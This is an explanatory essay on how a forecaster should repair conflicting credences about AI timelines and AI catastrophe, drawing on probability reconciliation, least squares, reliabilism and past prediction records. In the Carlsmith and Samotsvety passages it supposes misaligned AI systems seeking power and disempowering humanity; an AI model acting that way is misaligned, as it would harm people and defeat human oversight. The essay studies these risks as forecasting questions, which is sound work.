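# When AI Risk Credences Conflict: Should the One from the Least Reliable Process Be Revised?

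## How timelines and estimates of catastrophe come into conflict

People who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often state their views as credences, which are probabilities from 0 to 1 that express how strongly a person believes a claim. A timeline is one or more credences about when AI will reach a stated level of capability, such as doing any intellectual work that a human can do. A p(doom) is a credence that AI will cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or permanent disempowerment, by a stated date. The term p(doom) began as shorthand on internet forums and among AI researchers, and became widely known in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4.

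Timelines and estimates of catastrophe usually come from different kinds of thinking, and a person who holds both can end up with numbers that cannot all be right. One proposed solution is to revise the number that came from the least reliable kind of thinking.

### Three credences that do not fit

Let T be "human-level AI by 2040" and D be "AI catastrophe by 2040". A forecaster has studied trends in computing power and test scores, and puts P(T), her credence in T, at 0.80. She has also read arguments about what very capable AI systems would do, and from those she puts P(D given T), her conditional credence in catastrophe if human-level AI arrives by 2040, at 0.25. Then someone asks for her p(doom). She thinks the whole matter over and answers 0.05.

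Suppose, to keep things simple, that D can happen only if T does. The rules of probability then require that

P(D) = P(T) × P(D given T) = 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20.

Her answer was 0.05, so her credences are incoherent, meaning that they violate the rules of probability. Dropping the simplification would not fix this. If weaker AI could also cause a catastrophe, the cases without T would add to the 0.20, and 0.05 would still be too low.

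The same structure occurs outside AI. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) describes a person who gives himself a 0.40 chance of developing cancer, a 0.70 chance of dying from it if he does, and a 0.35 chance of dying from cancer. The first two multiply to 0.28, which conflicts with the third.

Any one of the forecaster's three numbers can absorb the whole correction while the other two stay put:

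| | P(T) | P(D given T) | P(D) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her credences now | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Raise the headline figure | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Cut the conditional credence | 0.80 | 0.0625 | 0.05 |
| Cut the timeline | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

All three repairs are coherent, and the rules of probability give no reason to prefer one, but they leave her with very different outlooks. Raising the headline figure quadruples her p(doom). If she cuts the conditional credence instead, she still expects human-level AI by 2040 but thinks it a quarter as likely to end in catastrophe. If she cuts the timeline estimate, her probability of human-level AI by 2040 falls to 20%. She could also coherently adjust two or three of the numbers by smaller amounts, and Lindley and colleagues give formulas for dividing the correction among them.

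The statistician Leonard Savage complained about this gap in 1954. In a passage that Lindley and colleagues quote, he wrote that probability theory lets a person detect an inconsistency but gives "no guidance" for choosing among the many ways to remove it.

The forecaster's timeline and her p(doom) are consistent with each other. A person can coherently hold P(T) = 0.80 and P(D) = 0.05 by thinking that human-level AI, if it comes, carries a 0.0625 chance of catastrophe. The conflict appears only when she adds her 0.25 credence in catastrophe given human-level AI. The only limit on the pair is that P(D) cannot exceed P(T), because the conditional credence cannot exceed 1. A timeline and a p(doom) together always imply a conditional credence, and a person who overlooks it may blame the wrong number. If a friend tells the forecaster that "80% by 2040" is inconsistent with "5% doom", she might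 lower her timeline estimate, even though the conflict is between the 0.05 and a 0.25 that she never mentioned.

The same mistake is easy to make with published forecasts. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) pooled the answers of eleven members. They gave 38% to an existential catastrophe from AI if artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that transforms the economy as much as cheap substitutes for all human labour would) arrives by 2070, and 25% to a takeover by 2100 by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend. The 38% assumes that the technology arrives, but the 25% does not, so dividing 25 by 38, which gives about two thirds, does not give takeover's share of the risk. Samotsvety also gave 81% to "transformative AI" by 2100. Dividing 0.25 by 0.81 puts the chance of takeover, if such AI arrives, at about 0.31, which is about four fifths of 0.38. Even this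 is rough, because the questions use different dates and definitions.

Pooling a group's forecasts question by question can produce an incoherence that no member holds. Samotsvety pooled this way, dropping the highest and lowest answers to each question and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds. Suppose one forecaster's credences for T, for D given T and for D are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.09, and another's are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.09. Each set is coherent, but the geometric means of their odds correspond to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.09. These are incoherent, because the first two require a credence in D of at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A conflict among a group's published numbers is therefore poor evidence that anyone in the group is confused, and the revision at issue is meant for conflicts within one person's credences.

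### How each process produces a number

A process is the way a person forms a credence, and a person can use several for the same claim. Lindley and colleagues give the example of the chance of a major energy crisis in the coming decade. A person could consider the whole situation and name a figure, or build an explicit model of supply and demand. She could also estimate the chance of an oil embargo, then the chance of a crisis with an embargo and without one. These processes generally give different figures.

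The forecaster's P(T) came from trend extrapolation, which extends a measured series into the future. The series might be scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) or training compute (the amount of calculation used to build a model). She estimates the growth rate, decides what level of the series would amount to human-level AI, and calculates when the curve will reach it. In an invented example, if compute grows fourfold a year from 2026 and human-level AI needs between one million and ten million times the present amount, the curve reaches that level in ten to twelve years, between 2036 and 2038. If growth slows to two and a half times a year, it takes fifteen to eighteen years, which is after 2040. Someone who gives the fast rate a probability of 0.80 and the slowdown 0.20 arrives at P(T) = 0.80. The level that counts as human-level and the odds of a slowdown are both judgements,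 and the rest is arithmetic, although some people who build such models also adjust the fitted curve by intuition.

Her P(D given T) came from conceptual argument: reasoning from what goals, intelligence or power imply, with few or no observed cases of the outcome. To get a number out of such an argument, a person can split it into steps, give each step a credence on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and multiply. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. *AI probability trees*, a summary of his reasoning, lists six steps with these credences:

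- by 2070 it becomes possible to build AI that outperforms the best humans at advanced tasks, can plan and has an accurate model of the world (65%)
- there are incentives to build it (80%)
- systems that are aligned, meaning that they pursue what their makers intend, are much harder to build than systems that only seem so (40%)
- some misaligned systems cause a trillion dollars of damage (65%)
- such systems permanently disempower humanity (40%)
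- this amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5%. The first step is a timeline, so the product of the other five, about 8%, corresponds to P(D given T). Carlsmith no longer fully endorses these figures, according to the summary. The forecaster Eli Lifland went through the same six steps in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* and reached 30%. Both men gave the first step 65%, so the sixfold gap comes entirely from the other five, which multiply to about 46% on Lifland's numbers. Multiplying the steps shows where two people disagree, but each factor is still a judgement about an argument.

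The forecaster reached the headline 0.05 by overall judgement, considering everything at once without a model or a chain of steps. This process can take in considerations that the other two leave out, such as a factor that isn't among the chain's six steps, even though it may look like the least reliable of the three.

### The rule, and what "least reliable" can mean

Under this rule, a person whose credences conflict identifies the process behind each one and revises only the credence from the least reliable process until the set is coherent. If the forecaster trusts overall judgement least, her P(D) rises to 0.20. If she trusts conceptual argument least, her P(D given T) falls to 0.0625. If she trusts trend extrapolation least, her P(T) falls to 0.20.

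Several people hold parts of this rule, though no author seems to have stated it in exactly this form. Savage, in a passage that Lindley and colleagues quote, observed that when opinions conflict "we sacrifice the unsure opinion to the sure ones", but added that he knew of no way to make "sure" and "unsure" less vague. A forum thread, *What do you do when you find out you have inconsistent probabilities?*, discusses someone whose credence in objective morality is 0.9, but whose credences about God and how God bears on morality imply a figure below 0.07. One commenter replied that which belief to revise depends on which one the person is less certain about.

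Savage and the forum reply both rank opinions by how sure the person is of them. The rule ranks the processes behind the opinions, which can give a different order because people are sometimes very sure of a figure they reached by a poor method. Carlsmith comes closer to the rule when he demotes a source of credences regardless of the number it produces. In a later essay on gut feeling and AI risk, he writes that he now puts less weight on his gut feeling about doom, which was comparatively sceptical.

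The answer depends heavily on what "reliable" means, and the word covers at least three different properties. In the strict sense, a process is reliable if its credences tend to be close to the truth on the questions people apply it to. Measuring this requires scoring past forecasts against what happened. One such test is calibration. A meteorologist is badly calibrated if it rains on only half of the days to which he assigns a two-thirds chance of rain. As Lindley and colleagues point out, his forecasts are still useful, because anyone who knows his habit can read his 2/3 as 1/2. This is a problem for the rule of revising the credence from the least reliable process, because the correction should be based on that process's past errors, and it may not be the amount that would make the credence consistent with the other two.

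A second property is evidential weight, the amount of evidence behind a credence, which is separate from how high or low the credence is. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Credal resilience* illustrates the difference with two coins. Someone has flipped coin A thousands of times and found it fair. Nobody has examined coin B, which could favour either side. The sensible credence in heads on the next toss is 0.5 for both. Suppose each coin then lands heads four times in a row. If coin A's earlier record was 1,000 heads in 2,000 tosses, the credence for A rises to about 0.501. For coin B, a person who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely should move to 5/6, or about 0.83. (Both results follow from Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of heads and two to the number of tosses before dividing.) The initial 0.5 didn't show this difference in weight, and the figures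 0.80, 0.25 and 0.05 likewise don't show how much evidence supports each.

The remaining property is instability, a credence's tendency to change with new evidence or further thought. Lindley and colleagues contrast a coin with a thumb-tack. Almost everyone will stick to a probability of 0.5 for the coin, but different ways of thinking about the tack can lead to very different probabilities that it lands on its head. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith called his own estimate of about 5% "highly-unstable".

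Low weight and instability go together in the coin example, but a credence can have one without the other. A doctor may have a full medical history behind a credence of 0.3 that a growth is malignant, and tomorrow's biopsy will still send that credence close to 0 or 1. The opposite case, a stable credence with little evidence behind it, matters more for P(D given T). *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* argues that where a kind of catastrophe has never happened, the data from uneventful years cannot decide between competing models, so the estimate continues to reflect the assumptions a person started with. If that is right, the forecaster's credence could stay at 0.25 for a decade only because she received no evidence that could change it, and its stability would not show that it was well supported.

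The rule requires reliability in the strict sense, rather than weight or stability, because revising a credence is meant to bring it closer to the truth. But 2040 has not arrived, and no forecast of T or D from trend extrapolation or conceptual argument has been scored. The forecaster has to judge the processes by their records on other questions, or by weight and stability, and which process seems least reliable may depend on which of these substitutes the forecaster uses.

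## The case for revising the least reliable credence

Even if the forecaster knew which of her three processes was least reliable, she would still need a reason to revise only the credence it produced. Philosophers have given part of that reason in their work on what makes a belief justified. The mathematics of measurement provides a better reason, and it also shows when revising only that credence makes things worse.

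### Reliability and justification

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that caused it, a view philosophers call process reliabilism. He based this on the observation that processes most people regard as bad ways to form beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, all produce a lot of errors, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true beliefs.

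On this view, justification comes in degrees. Jones has less justification for believing he saw a mountain goat if he glimpsed it from a great distance than if he had a good look from 30 yards, because quick looks at distant things lead to more mistakes. Goldman wrote about beliefs that are either true or false, but the idea extends naturally to credences. If conceptual argument is the forecaster's least reliable process, her 0.25 is less justified than her 0.80 or her 0.05, however compelling she finds the arguments behind it.

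Process reliabilism also implies that the forecaster can't use her 0.20 to overrule her 0.05 for p(doom) without first deciding how much she trusts the conceptual argument behind the 0.25. She gets the 0.20 by multiplying, and Goldman calls such a process conditionally reliable, meaning that its outputs are generally true when its inputs are. But he counts the output as justified only if the inputs are justified too, so any problem with the 0.25 also affects the 0.20, even if the multiplication is correct.

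Goldman's account of justification only partly supports the rule. He held that people can have justified beliefs without knowing that they are justified, but a forecaster can't apply the rule without knowing which of her processes is less reliable. She also has to decide what her processes are. Goldman conceded that someone can describe a process so narrowly that it happens only once, which makes it either completely reliable or completely unreliable. A description can also be too broad. "Trend extrapolation" covers forecasts of next year's electricity demand as well as of human-level AI by 2040, and success with electricity may tell her little about AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, which is how well a method does across all or many of its uses, from local reliability, which is how well it does in situations linked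 to the one at hand. A forecaster revising a credence about AI would want to know how reliable her processes are locally.

A forecaster who knows that the 0.25 is the least justified of the three credences still doesn't know how far to move it, or whether to leave the other two unchanged.

### The argument from error

A simple calculation partly fills that gap. A credence is badly wrong, in the sense used here, if it is far from what good use of the evidence would give. Suppose that, before noticing any conflict, the forecaster thinks the chance of being badly wrong is 0.1 for her timeline, 0.5 for her conditional credence and 0.3 for her headline figure. Suppose also that these errors are independent, and that her credences conflict if and only if at least one of them is badly wrong.

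The chance that all three are sound is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.315. Every error produces a conflict, so the chance of a conflict is 0.685. By Bayes' theorem, once she has found a conflict, the chance that a given credence is wrong is its original chance of being wrong divided by 0.685.

| | Chance of being wrong before | Chance given a conflict | Chance that it alone is wrong, given a conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
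| P(T) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| P(D given T) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| P(D) | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

The middle column adds up to more than 1 because two or three credences can be wrong together, which happens in 29% of conflicts.

If she is going to revise only one credence, it should be the conditional one, because it is the most likely to be wrong. But it is sound in about 27% of conflicts, and in those cases she would be changing it to fit a bad credence. Revising it alone is the right repair only 46% of the time.

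Finding the conflict multiplied all three chances by the same factor, about 1.46. This gave her a reason to worry about her credences in general, but her view about which one is most likely wrong still comes entirely from the chances she started with, so if those were guesses, the 0.73 is too.

The calculation also treats every conflict alike, whatever its size. Her credences conflict by a factor of four, and some of them are far more likely to be off by that much than others. Nor does the calculation account for errors that cancel. If her timeline credence were double what it should be and her conditional credence half what it should be, their product would be right and she would never notice the errors. A better argument would account for the size of errors.

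### The argument from measurement

Surveyors face a similar problem when their measurements of the three angles of a flat triangle add up to 181 degrees. At least one measurement is wrong, and probably all three are, by different amounts. The standard remedy, least squares, adjusts the angles to add up to 180 degrees while minimizing the sum of the squared changes, each divided by that measurement's error variance (its average squared error). If one measurement has eight times the error variance of each of the others, it is reduced by 0.8 degrees.

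Lindley and colleagues apply the same method to credences, using the rules of probability in place of the rules of geometry. They point out that the surveyor has an easier job because he can measure an angle again, whereas a person who assesses the same probability twice will probably remember her first answer.

For the forecaster, the algebra is simplest in logarithms, which turn the product rule into a sum. Coherence requires

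ln P(T) + ln P(D given T) = ln P(D).

Her credences miss this by

m = ln 0.80 + ln 0.25 − ln 0.05 = ln 4 ≈ 1.386.

Let U, V and W be the error variances of the logarithms of her timeline, conditional credence and headline figure, and let x, y and z be the changes she makes to those logarithms. Least squares minimises

x²/U + y²/V + z²/W, subject to x + y − z = −m.

Raising x or y by a small amount does the same to the mismatch as lowering z by that amount. At the minimum, then, there can't be anything to gain by shifting a little of the correction from one credence to another, which means that x/U = y/V = −z/W. Call this common value k. Putting x = kU, y = kV and z = −kW into the constraint gives k(U + V + W) = −m, and so

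x = −mU/(U + V + W)
y = −mV/(U + V + W)
z = +mW/(U + V + W).

Each credence moves in proportion to its error variance. Suppose the standard errors (the square roots of the variances) are 0.2 for the timeline, 1.0 for the conditional credence and 0.3 for the headline figure. A standard error of 1.0 in logarithms means the credence is typically off by a factor of about 2.7 either way, so her 0.25 could easily be 0.09 or 0.68. The factor is about 1.2 for a standard error of 0.2. The variances are 0.04, 1.00 and 0.09, and they sum to 1.13.

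| | Standard error | Share of the correction | Before | After least squares | After the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(T) | 0.2 | 4% | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| P(D given T) | 1.0 | 88% | 0.25 | 0.073 | 0.0625 |
| P(D) | 0.3 | 8% | 0.05 | 0.056 | 0.05 |

Least squares gives almost the same result as the rule here. As the conditional credence's variance grows while the others stay fixed, its share of the correction approaches 100%, so the two methods agree in the limit. The share rises quickly because variance is the square of the standard error. A credence with three times the standard error of each of the others takes 9/11 of the correction, or 82%, and one with ten times their standard error takes 98%.

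The size of the conflict also favors revising the conditional credence. To explain a factor of four by itself, the timeline would have to be off by almost seven of its own standard errors and the headline figure by 4.6 of its own, but the conditional credence by only 1.4. If the errors are normally distributed, processes this noisy would produce a mismatch at least this large about one time in five, so the conflict as a whole isn't surprising.

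I think the best argument for revising the least reliable credence is that doing so takes little effort and is close to optimal when one process is much less reliable than the others.

The rule replaces her 0.25 with 0.05/0.80, so the error in the new conditional credence comes only from the other two numbers. The variance of that error is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, so the standard error falls from 1.0 to 0.36. Least squares would reduce it to 0.34. She gets almost all of the available improvement by changing one number, and she doesn't need exact variances.

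### When the least reliable credence is not unreliable enough

The rule doesn't always improve accuracy, because the revised credence takes on the errors of the two credences she derived it from. By the same calculation, if the errors are independent, the revised credence is more accurate than the old one only when the old one's variance was larger than the other two variances combined.

Being the least reliable of the three doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the standard errors are 0.8 for the timeline, 1.0 for the conditional credence and 0.9 for the headline figure. The conditional credence is still the least reliable, so under the rule she replaces it. But the replacement has a variance of 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45, so its standard error is 1.2, which is worse than the original 1.0. Least squares would give the conditional credence 41% of the correction and reduce its standard error to about 0.77.

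So the rule works only if the least reliable process is much less reliable than the others, but a process can rank last by a small margin.

It also needs a scale on which to measure errors. An error of 0.05 is minor for a credence of 0.80 but large for a credence of 0.05. Suppose the forecaster thinks her three credences are equally reliable. If she means that their errors are the same size on a logarithmic scale, least squares lowers her timeline credence from 0.80 to 0.50 and gives 0.16 for the conditional credence and 0.079 for the headline figure. If she means the same size in plain probability, the timeline credence falls only to about 0.78, and the other two become about 0.18 and 0.14.

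Which credence ranks as least reliable can depend on the scale used to measure error. The timeline figure of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.2 in its logarithm, or roughly 0.16 in probability, while the headline figure of 0.05 has a standard error of 1.0 in its logarithm, or roughly 0.05 in probability. The headline figure is therefore much less reliable than the timeline on the logarithmic scale, but more reliable in plain probability. Logarithms seem the better choice for small risks, where people care whether a figure is 1% or 5%, but that is a judgement about which errors matter.

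Logarithms also have a defect: they can push a probability above 1. Suppose the headline figure had been 0.40 instead of 0.05, and trend extrapolation was the least reliable process, with a standard error of 1.0 against 0.2 for conceptual argument and 0.3 for overall judgement. Least squares would then raise the timeline credence, P(T), to 1.48. The rule would require an even higher value, 0.40/0.25 = 1.6. No possible value of P(T) can reconcile the other two credences, so nobody could follow the rule in this case. Capping P(T) at 1 would let her complete the calculation, but it would make her certain of human-level AI by 2040 because two other credences conflict.

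Lindley and colleagues often use log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which always convert back to a probability between 0 and 1. But with log-odds the product rule is no longer a simple sum, so a computer has to find the minimum by successive approximation. They regard this as a basic difficulty, because probabilities sometimes add and sometimes multiply, and a scale that simplifies one operation complicates the other.

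The revision also depends on what the errors are measured against. In what Lindley and colleagues call the internal approach, a person has coherent underlying probabilities but distorts them when she states them, and least squares estimates the underlying ones. In the external approach, an investigator treats the stated numbers as evidence about the world and updates her own credences on them. The answers can differ a lot. In one of their examples, someone gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.3. The internal approach reconciles these to 0.65 for the event. An investigator who starts at 0.5 and thinks the person is a good but timid judge ends up at 0.77. In an extreme case, a meteorologist says 0.6 before every rainy day and 0.4 before every dry one, so anyone who knows this can be sure of rain on hearing 0.6.

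The rule is meant to bring the forecaster's credences closer to the truth, so she needs standard errors that measure their distance from the truth. If she bases the standard errors on how firmly she holds each credence, the revision will only make her existing views more consistent.

### Errors that two credences share

It is hard to believe that the errors in the two catastrophe credences are independent, as we have assumed so far. Lindley and colleagues note that someone who assesses the probability of an event, and then its probability given some condition, will often consider the same factors both times. If the forecaster overestimates how hard it is to control capable AI systems, both her 0.25 and her 0.05 will be too high.

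Suppose overall judgement is no better than conceptual argument, so that the standard errors are 0.2, 1.0 and 1.0. With independent errors, the timeline takes 0.04/2.04 of the correction, or 2%, and the catastrophe credences split the rest. Now let their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The covariance K, which measures how much the errors vary together, is 0.9 × 1.0 × 1.0 = 0.9. The headline figure enters the mismatch with a minus sign, so the shared part of the error cancels out, and the variance of the mismatch drops from 2.04 to

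U + V + W − 2K = 0.04 + 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.24.

The timeline's share becomes U/0.24. The conditional credence's share is (V − K)/0.24 and the headline figure's is (W − K)/0.24.

| | Share, independent errors | Repaired value | Share, correlation 0.9 | Repaired value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(T) | 2% | 0.78 | 17% | 0.63 |
| P(D given T) | 49% | 0.13 | 42% | 0.14 |
| P(D) | 49% | 0.099 | 42% | 0.089 |

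The timeline's share of the correction is more than eight times larger than before, although none of the credences has become more or less reliable. If she has inflated 0.25 and 0.05 by the same factor, dividing 0.05 by 0.25 removes the inflation and gives 0.20, which is what her timeline would have to be. The closer the correlation is to 1, the more weight she should give that 0.20 as evidence about her timeline. Above a correlation of 0.96, the most reliable of the three credences takes the largest share of the correction, which is the opposite of what the rule recommends.

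With the original standard errors of 0.2, 1.0 and 0.3, and again a correlation of 0.9 between the two catastrophe credences, least squares moves the timeline credence to 0.73, the conditional credence from 0.25 to 0.045 and p(doom) from 0.05 to 0.033. Her p(doom) falls even though it was already too low to fit with the other two credences. This is because the conflict is strong evidence that her conditional credence is too high, and whatever made it too high probably raised her p(doom) as well. Revising only one of the three credences could not produce this result.

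Lindley and colleagues reach a milder conclusion about correlation. In their energy-crisis example, a person gives the crisis a probability of 0.70, but her conditional probabilities imply 0.65. The reconciled value is 0.67 whether the errors are independent or have correlations of 0.5. However, the precision (1 divided by the variance) triples if the errors are independent and rises by only 50% if they are correlated. They take this pattern to be a general tendency.

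The forecaster's p(doom) fits that pattern. In the table it moves only from 0.099 to 0.089, but the repair removes 49% of the variance of its logarithm when errors are independent and 4% when they are correlated. Her timeline doesn't fit the pattern, because it drops from 0.78 to 0.63. Correlation therefore matters fairly little in this case to someone who only needs to choose a p(doom), though she shouldn't think that reconciling her credences has made the number much more accurate. Someone deciding which credence to revise does need to take correlation into account.

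### Choosing the nearest coherent credences

A separate line of research arrives at similar repairs by finding the coherent credences closest to the incoherent ones. Osherson, Lane and colleagues tried this in *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, asking individual college students for the chances of simple and complex weather events. No student's answers were coherent, but the researchers found coherent probabilities close to each student's answers.

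Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, addressed the same problem for panels of experts, whose combined judgements are usually incoherent. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) traces their method, the coherent approximation principle, to a principle of "minimal mutilation", which is to change the original credences as little as possible. Predd and colleagues (2008), in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, developed the method for panels where some experts don't answer every question. That version suits the forecaster quite well, because she can treat her three processes as three experts who each answered one question and abstained on the others.

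Both of these methods give every expert the same weight. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew 2018) generalises them by weighting each expert's distance from the candidate credences and choosing the coherent credences with the smallest weighted total distance. Least squares is the case where distance means squared difference and each weight is inversely proportional to the error variance. With standard errors of 0.2, 1.0 and 0.3, the forecaster's weights would be about 0.67 for the timeline, 0.03 for the conditional credence and 0.30 for the headline figure.

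Pettigrew also gives a reason to prefer the nearest coherent credences, and it counts against the rule. He imagines an epidemiologist, Amira, whose credence that the next flu pandemic will occur in 2019 is 0.5 and whose credence that it won't is 0.1, though the two should add up to 1. With squared distance and equal weights, the nearest coherent pair is 0.7 and 0.3. A pair's inaccuracy is its squared distance from the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Moving to the coherent pair lowers Amira's inaccuracy from 0.26 to 0.18 if the pandemic comes in 2019 and from 1.06 to 0.98 if it doesn't, so she is more accurate either way. Predd and others published a theorem in 2009 that extends this guarantee to a large family of distance measures.

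Revising only one credence is a bet on which one was wrong, so it loses the guarantee of a better score whether or not the pandemic comes. If Amira keeps her 0.5 and raises the 0.1 to 0.5, her score worsens from 0.26 to 0.50 when the pandemic comes. If she keeps the 0.1 and raises the 0.5 to 0.9, it worsens from 1.06 to 1.62 when the pandemic doesn't come.

A defender of the rule can accept this. A small improvement in every case may be worth less than a large improvement in the likely case, and someone with good evidence that one number is faulty should be willing to bet on it. The guarantee also doesn't apply directly to the forecaster, because it concerns credences in events and her 0.25 is a conditional credence. For events, any average of two coherent sets is coherent, and Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, use this to prove that there is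 exactly one nearest coherent set. An average of coherent sets that include conditional credences can be incoherent, as happens when the two forecasters' credences are averaged in the earlier pooling example.

Weighting seems to help when there is enough information to set the weights. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, Wang, Kulkarni and Poor tested it on nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 US presidential election, from about 16,000 people. They weighted each person by two measures of likely credibility, and the result was significantly more accurate than coherent approximation with equal weights. They had around thirty estimates per person, whereas the forecaster has one from each process.

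Pettigrew's method takes the weights as given, but Hess and Levine describe a case in which the weights have a clear meaning. In this case, each estimate is a frequency that someone observed in independent trials, such as 3 successes in 12. If each estimate's weight is its number of trials, and distance takes a certain logarithmic form, the nearest coherent credences are the ones that make the observed results most probable.

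Their case gives a way to check whether a standard error is believable. For a frequency p observed in n trials, the variance of its logarithm is roughly (1 − p)/(np). A standard error of 1.0 around 0.25 therefore corresponds to about 3 trials, and 0.2 around 0.80 to about 6, but 0.3 around 0.05 corresponds to about 211. By assigning that last standard error to her overall judgement, the forecaster was claiming to know her p(doom) as precisely as if she had counted the catastrophes in more than two hundred comparable cases.

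## The view that trend-based timelines deserve more trust

The forecaster gave her timeline a standard error of 0.2, the smallest of the three, so least squares barely moved it. A defender of that choice would say that the timeline, unlike her two catastrophe credences, is extrapolated from measurements. On this view, she should keep P(T) at 0.80 and revise one or both of the catastrophe credences, 0.25 and 0.05.

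A trend in test scores is based on many data points that other people can check. It also gives predictions with dates. If someone claims that AI systems will manage tasks twice as long every seven months, anyone can check a year later how far off the claim was. Nobody can do that for a credence of 0.25 in catastrophe given human-level AI, at least until human-level AI exists.

Steady doubling also limits how far a mistake about a quantity's present level can move a forecast date. If the quantity doubles every seven months, misjudging its present level by a factor of four shifts the date at which it reaches any later level by only 14 months. An error of that size is small in a forecast for 2040, though serious in one for 2028.

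These are reasons to expect that errors in a trend will be discovered, but they don't show that the errors are small. However, people have been extrapolating computing trends for decades, and enough time has passed to check some of their predictions.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil projected exponential trends in computing and described how people would be using the results in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. For *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers work through them in random order. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011. One volunteer judged all 172, the others judged at least ten each, and together they made 531 assessments.

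| Verdict | Assessments | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not classify | 58 | 11% |

The top two rows add up to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues consider this impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific. One was that people would harvest spare computing power over the internet to build virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. But the study had no baseline, such as another futurist's predictions for the same year, so it's hard to say how good 42% is.

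A separate group of volunteers was harsher. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports their combined verdicts as 30% true and 57% false, although that exercise was not blinded or randomised. In his own reviews, Kurzweil gave himself 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model, in which computing trends continue, deserves more attention than his personal judgement, because he seems to make poor use of feedback.

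The 42% reflects Kurzweil's guesses about what people would do with faster computers as well as his trend extrapolation. His twenty-year predictions did much worse. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 34 volunteers judged 105 of his statements about 2019 and rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false. Several of the worst failures concerned virtual reality. For instance, Kurzweil had expected phone calls to routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eye.

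Some of his readers think he gets the facts right but the dates wrong by about a decade. Even if they are right, accuracy about the facts does little to make up for that error in a timeline, which is a claim about dates.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Predictions of human-level AI itself have done badly. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline for AI with human-like abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if the prediction was a range, the year given a 50% chance if it was stated as a probability, and the median answer if the source had polled several experts. When dates beyond 2100 were excluded, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts.

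A standard deviation measures how far predictions are from each other, and nobody could yet compare them with the true date. It does set a minimum for their error, though. For any true date t,

average of (prediction − t)² = variance of the predictions + (mean prediction − t)².

The last term can't be negative, so the root-mean-square error of the expert dates is at least 26 years whenever human-level AI arrives.

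The predicted dates for AI also cluster, with about a third falling 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whether in the 1960s or the 2000s. Armstrong and Sotala found the same pattern in 15 predictions whose dates had already passed.

The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data didn't record who was an expert. The researchers had apparently misread a column that recorded how each predictor reached the date. The 62 "experts" matched the 62 predictions marked "expert authority", roughly those based on expert intuition without further reasons. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post with the same title. Kurzweil and at least four other people appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups.

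The comparison of 26 years with 27 therefore happened to compare processes. Dates from unexplained expert intuition varied about as much as dates with some other support, which included models and trends. Grace thinks these categories are close to random, because the same person might mention a hardware trend one time and omit it the next. If the categories were clean, the result would count against trend extrapolation. When Armstrong redid the comparison by profession, he found that researchers working on general AI placed 54% of their dates 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% for other AI researchers, though he called the data "incredibly sparse".

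Some of the 95 dates were based on the same trends Kurzweil used, in an argument that Armstrong and Sotala call "Moore's law hence AI". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The predictor estimates how many operations a brain performs each second, works out when computers will match it, and expects AI at about that time. Moore's law was a great success, and Armstrong and colleagues could think of few plausible ways history could have gone that would have made it fail. But the claim that AI will follow once computers are fast enough rests on the predictor's judgement.

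Armstrong and colleagues distinguish grind from insight. Grind is progress that comes from enough work and money, and people can often predict it quite well. If human-level AI also needs insight, or new ideas, predicting when it will arrive is more like guessing when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have worked on since the nineteenth century. So a hardware trend can be used to date human-level AI only if grind is enough to produce it.

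### How fast are task lengths growing?

Forecasters now have a data series more closely related to human-level AI than transistor counts are. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tests them on 228 tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long each task takes a skilled human. For each system, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures difficulty by human time, so a system with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster.

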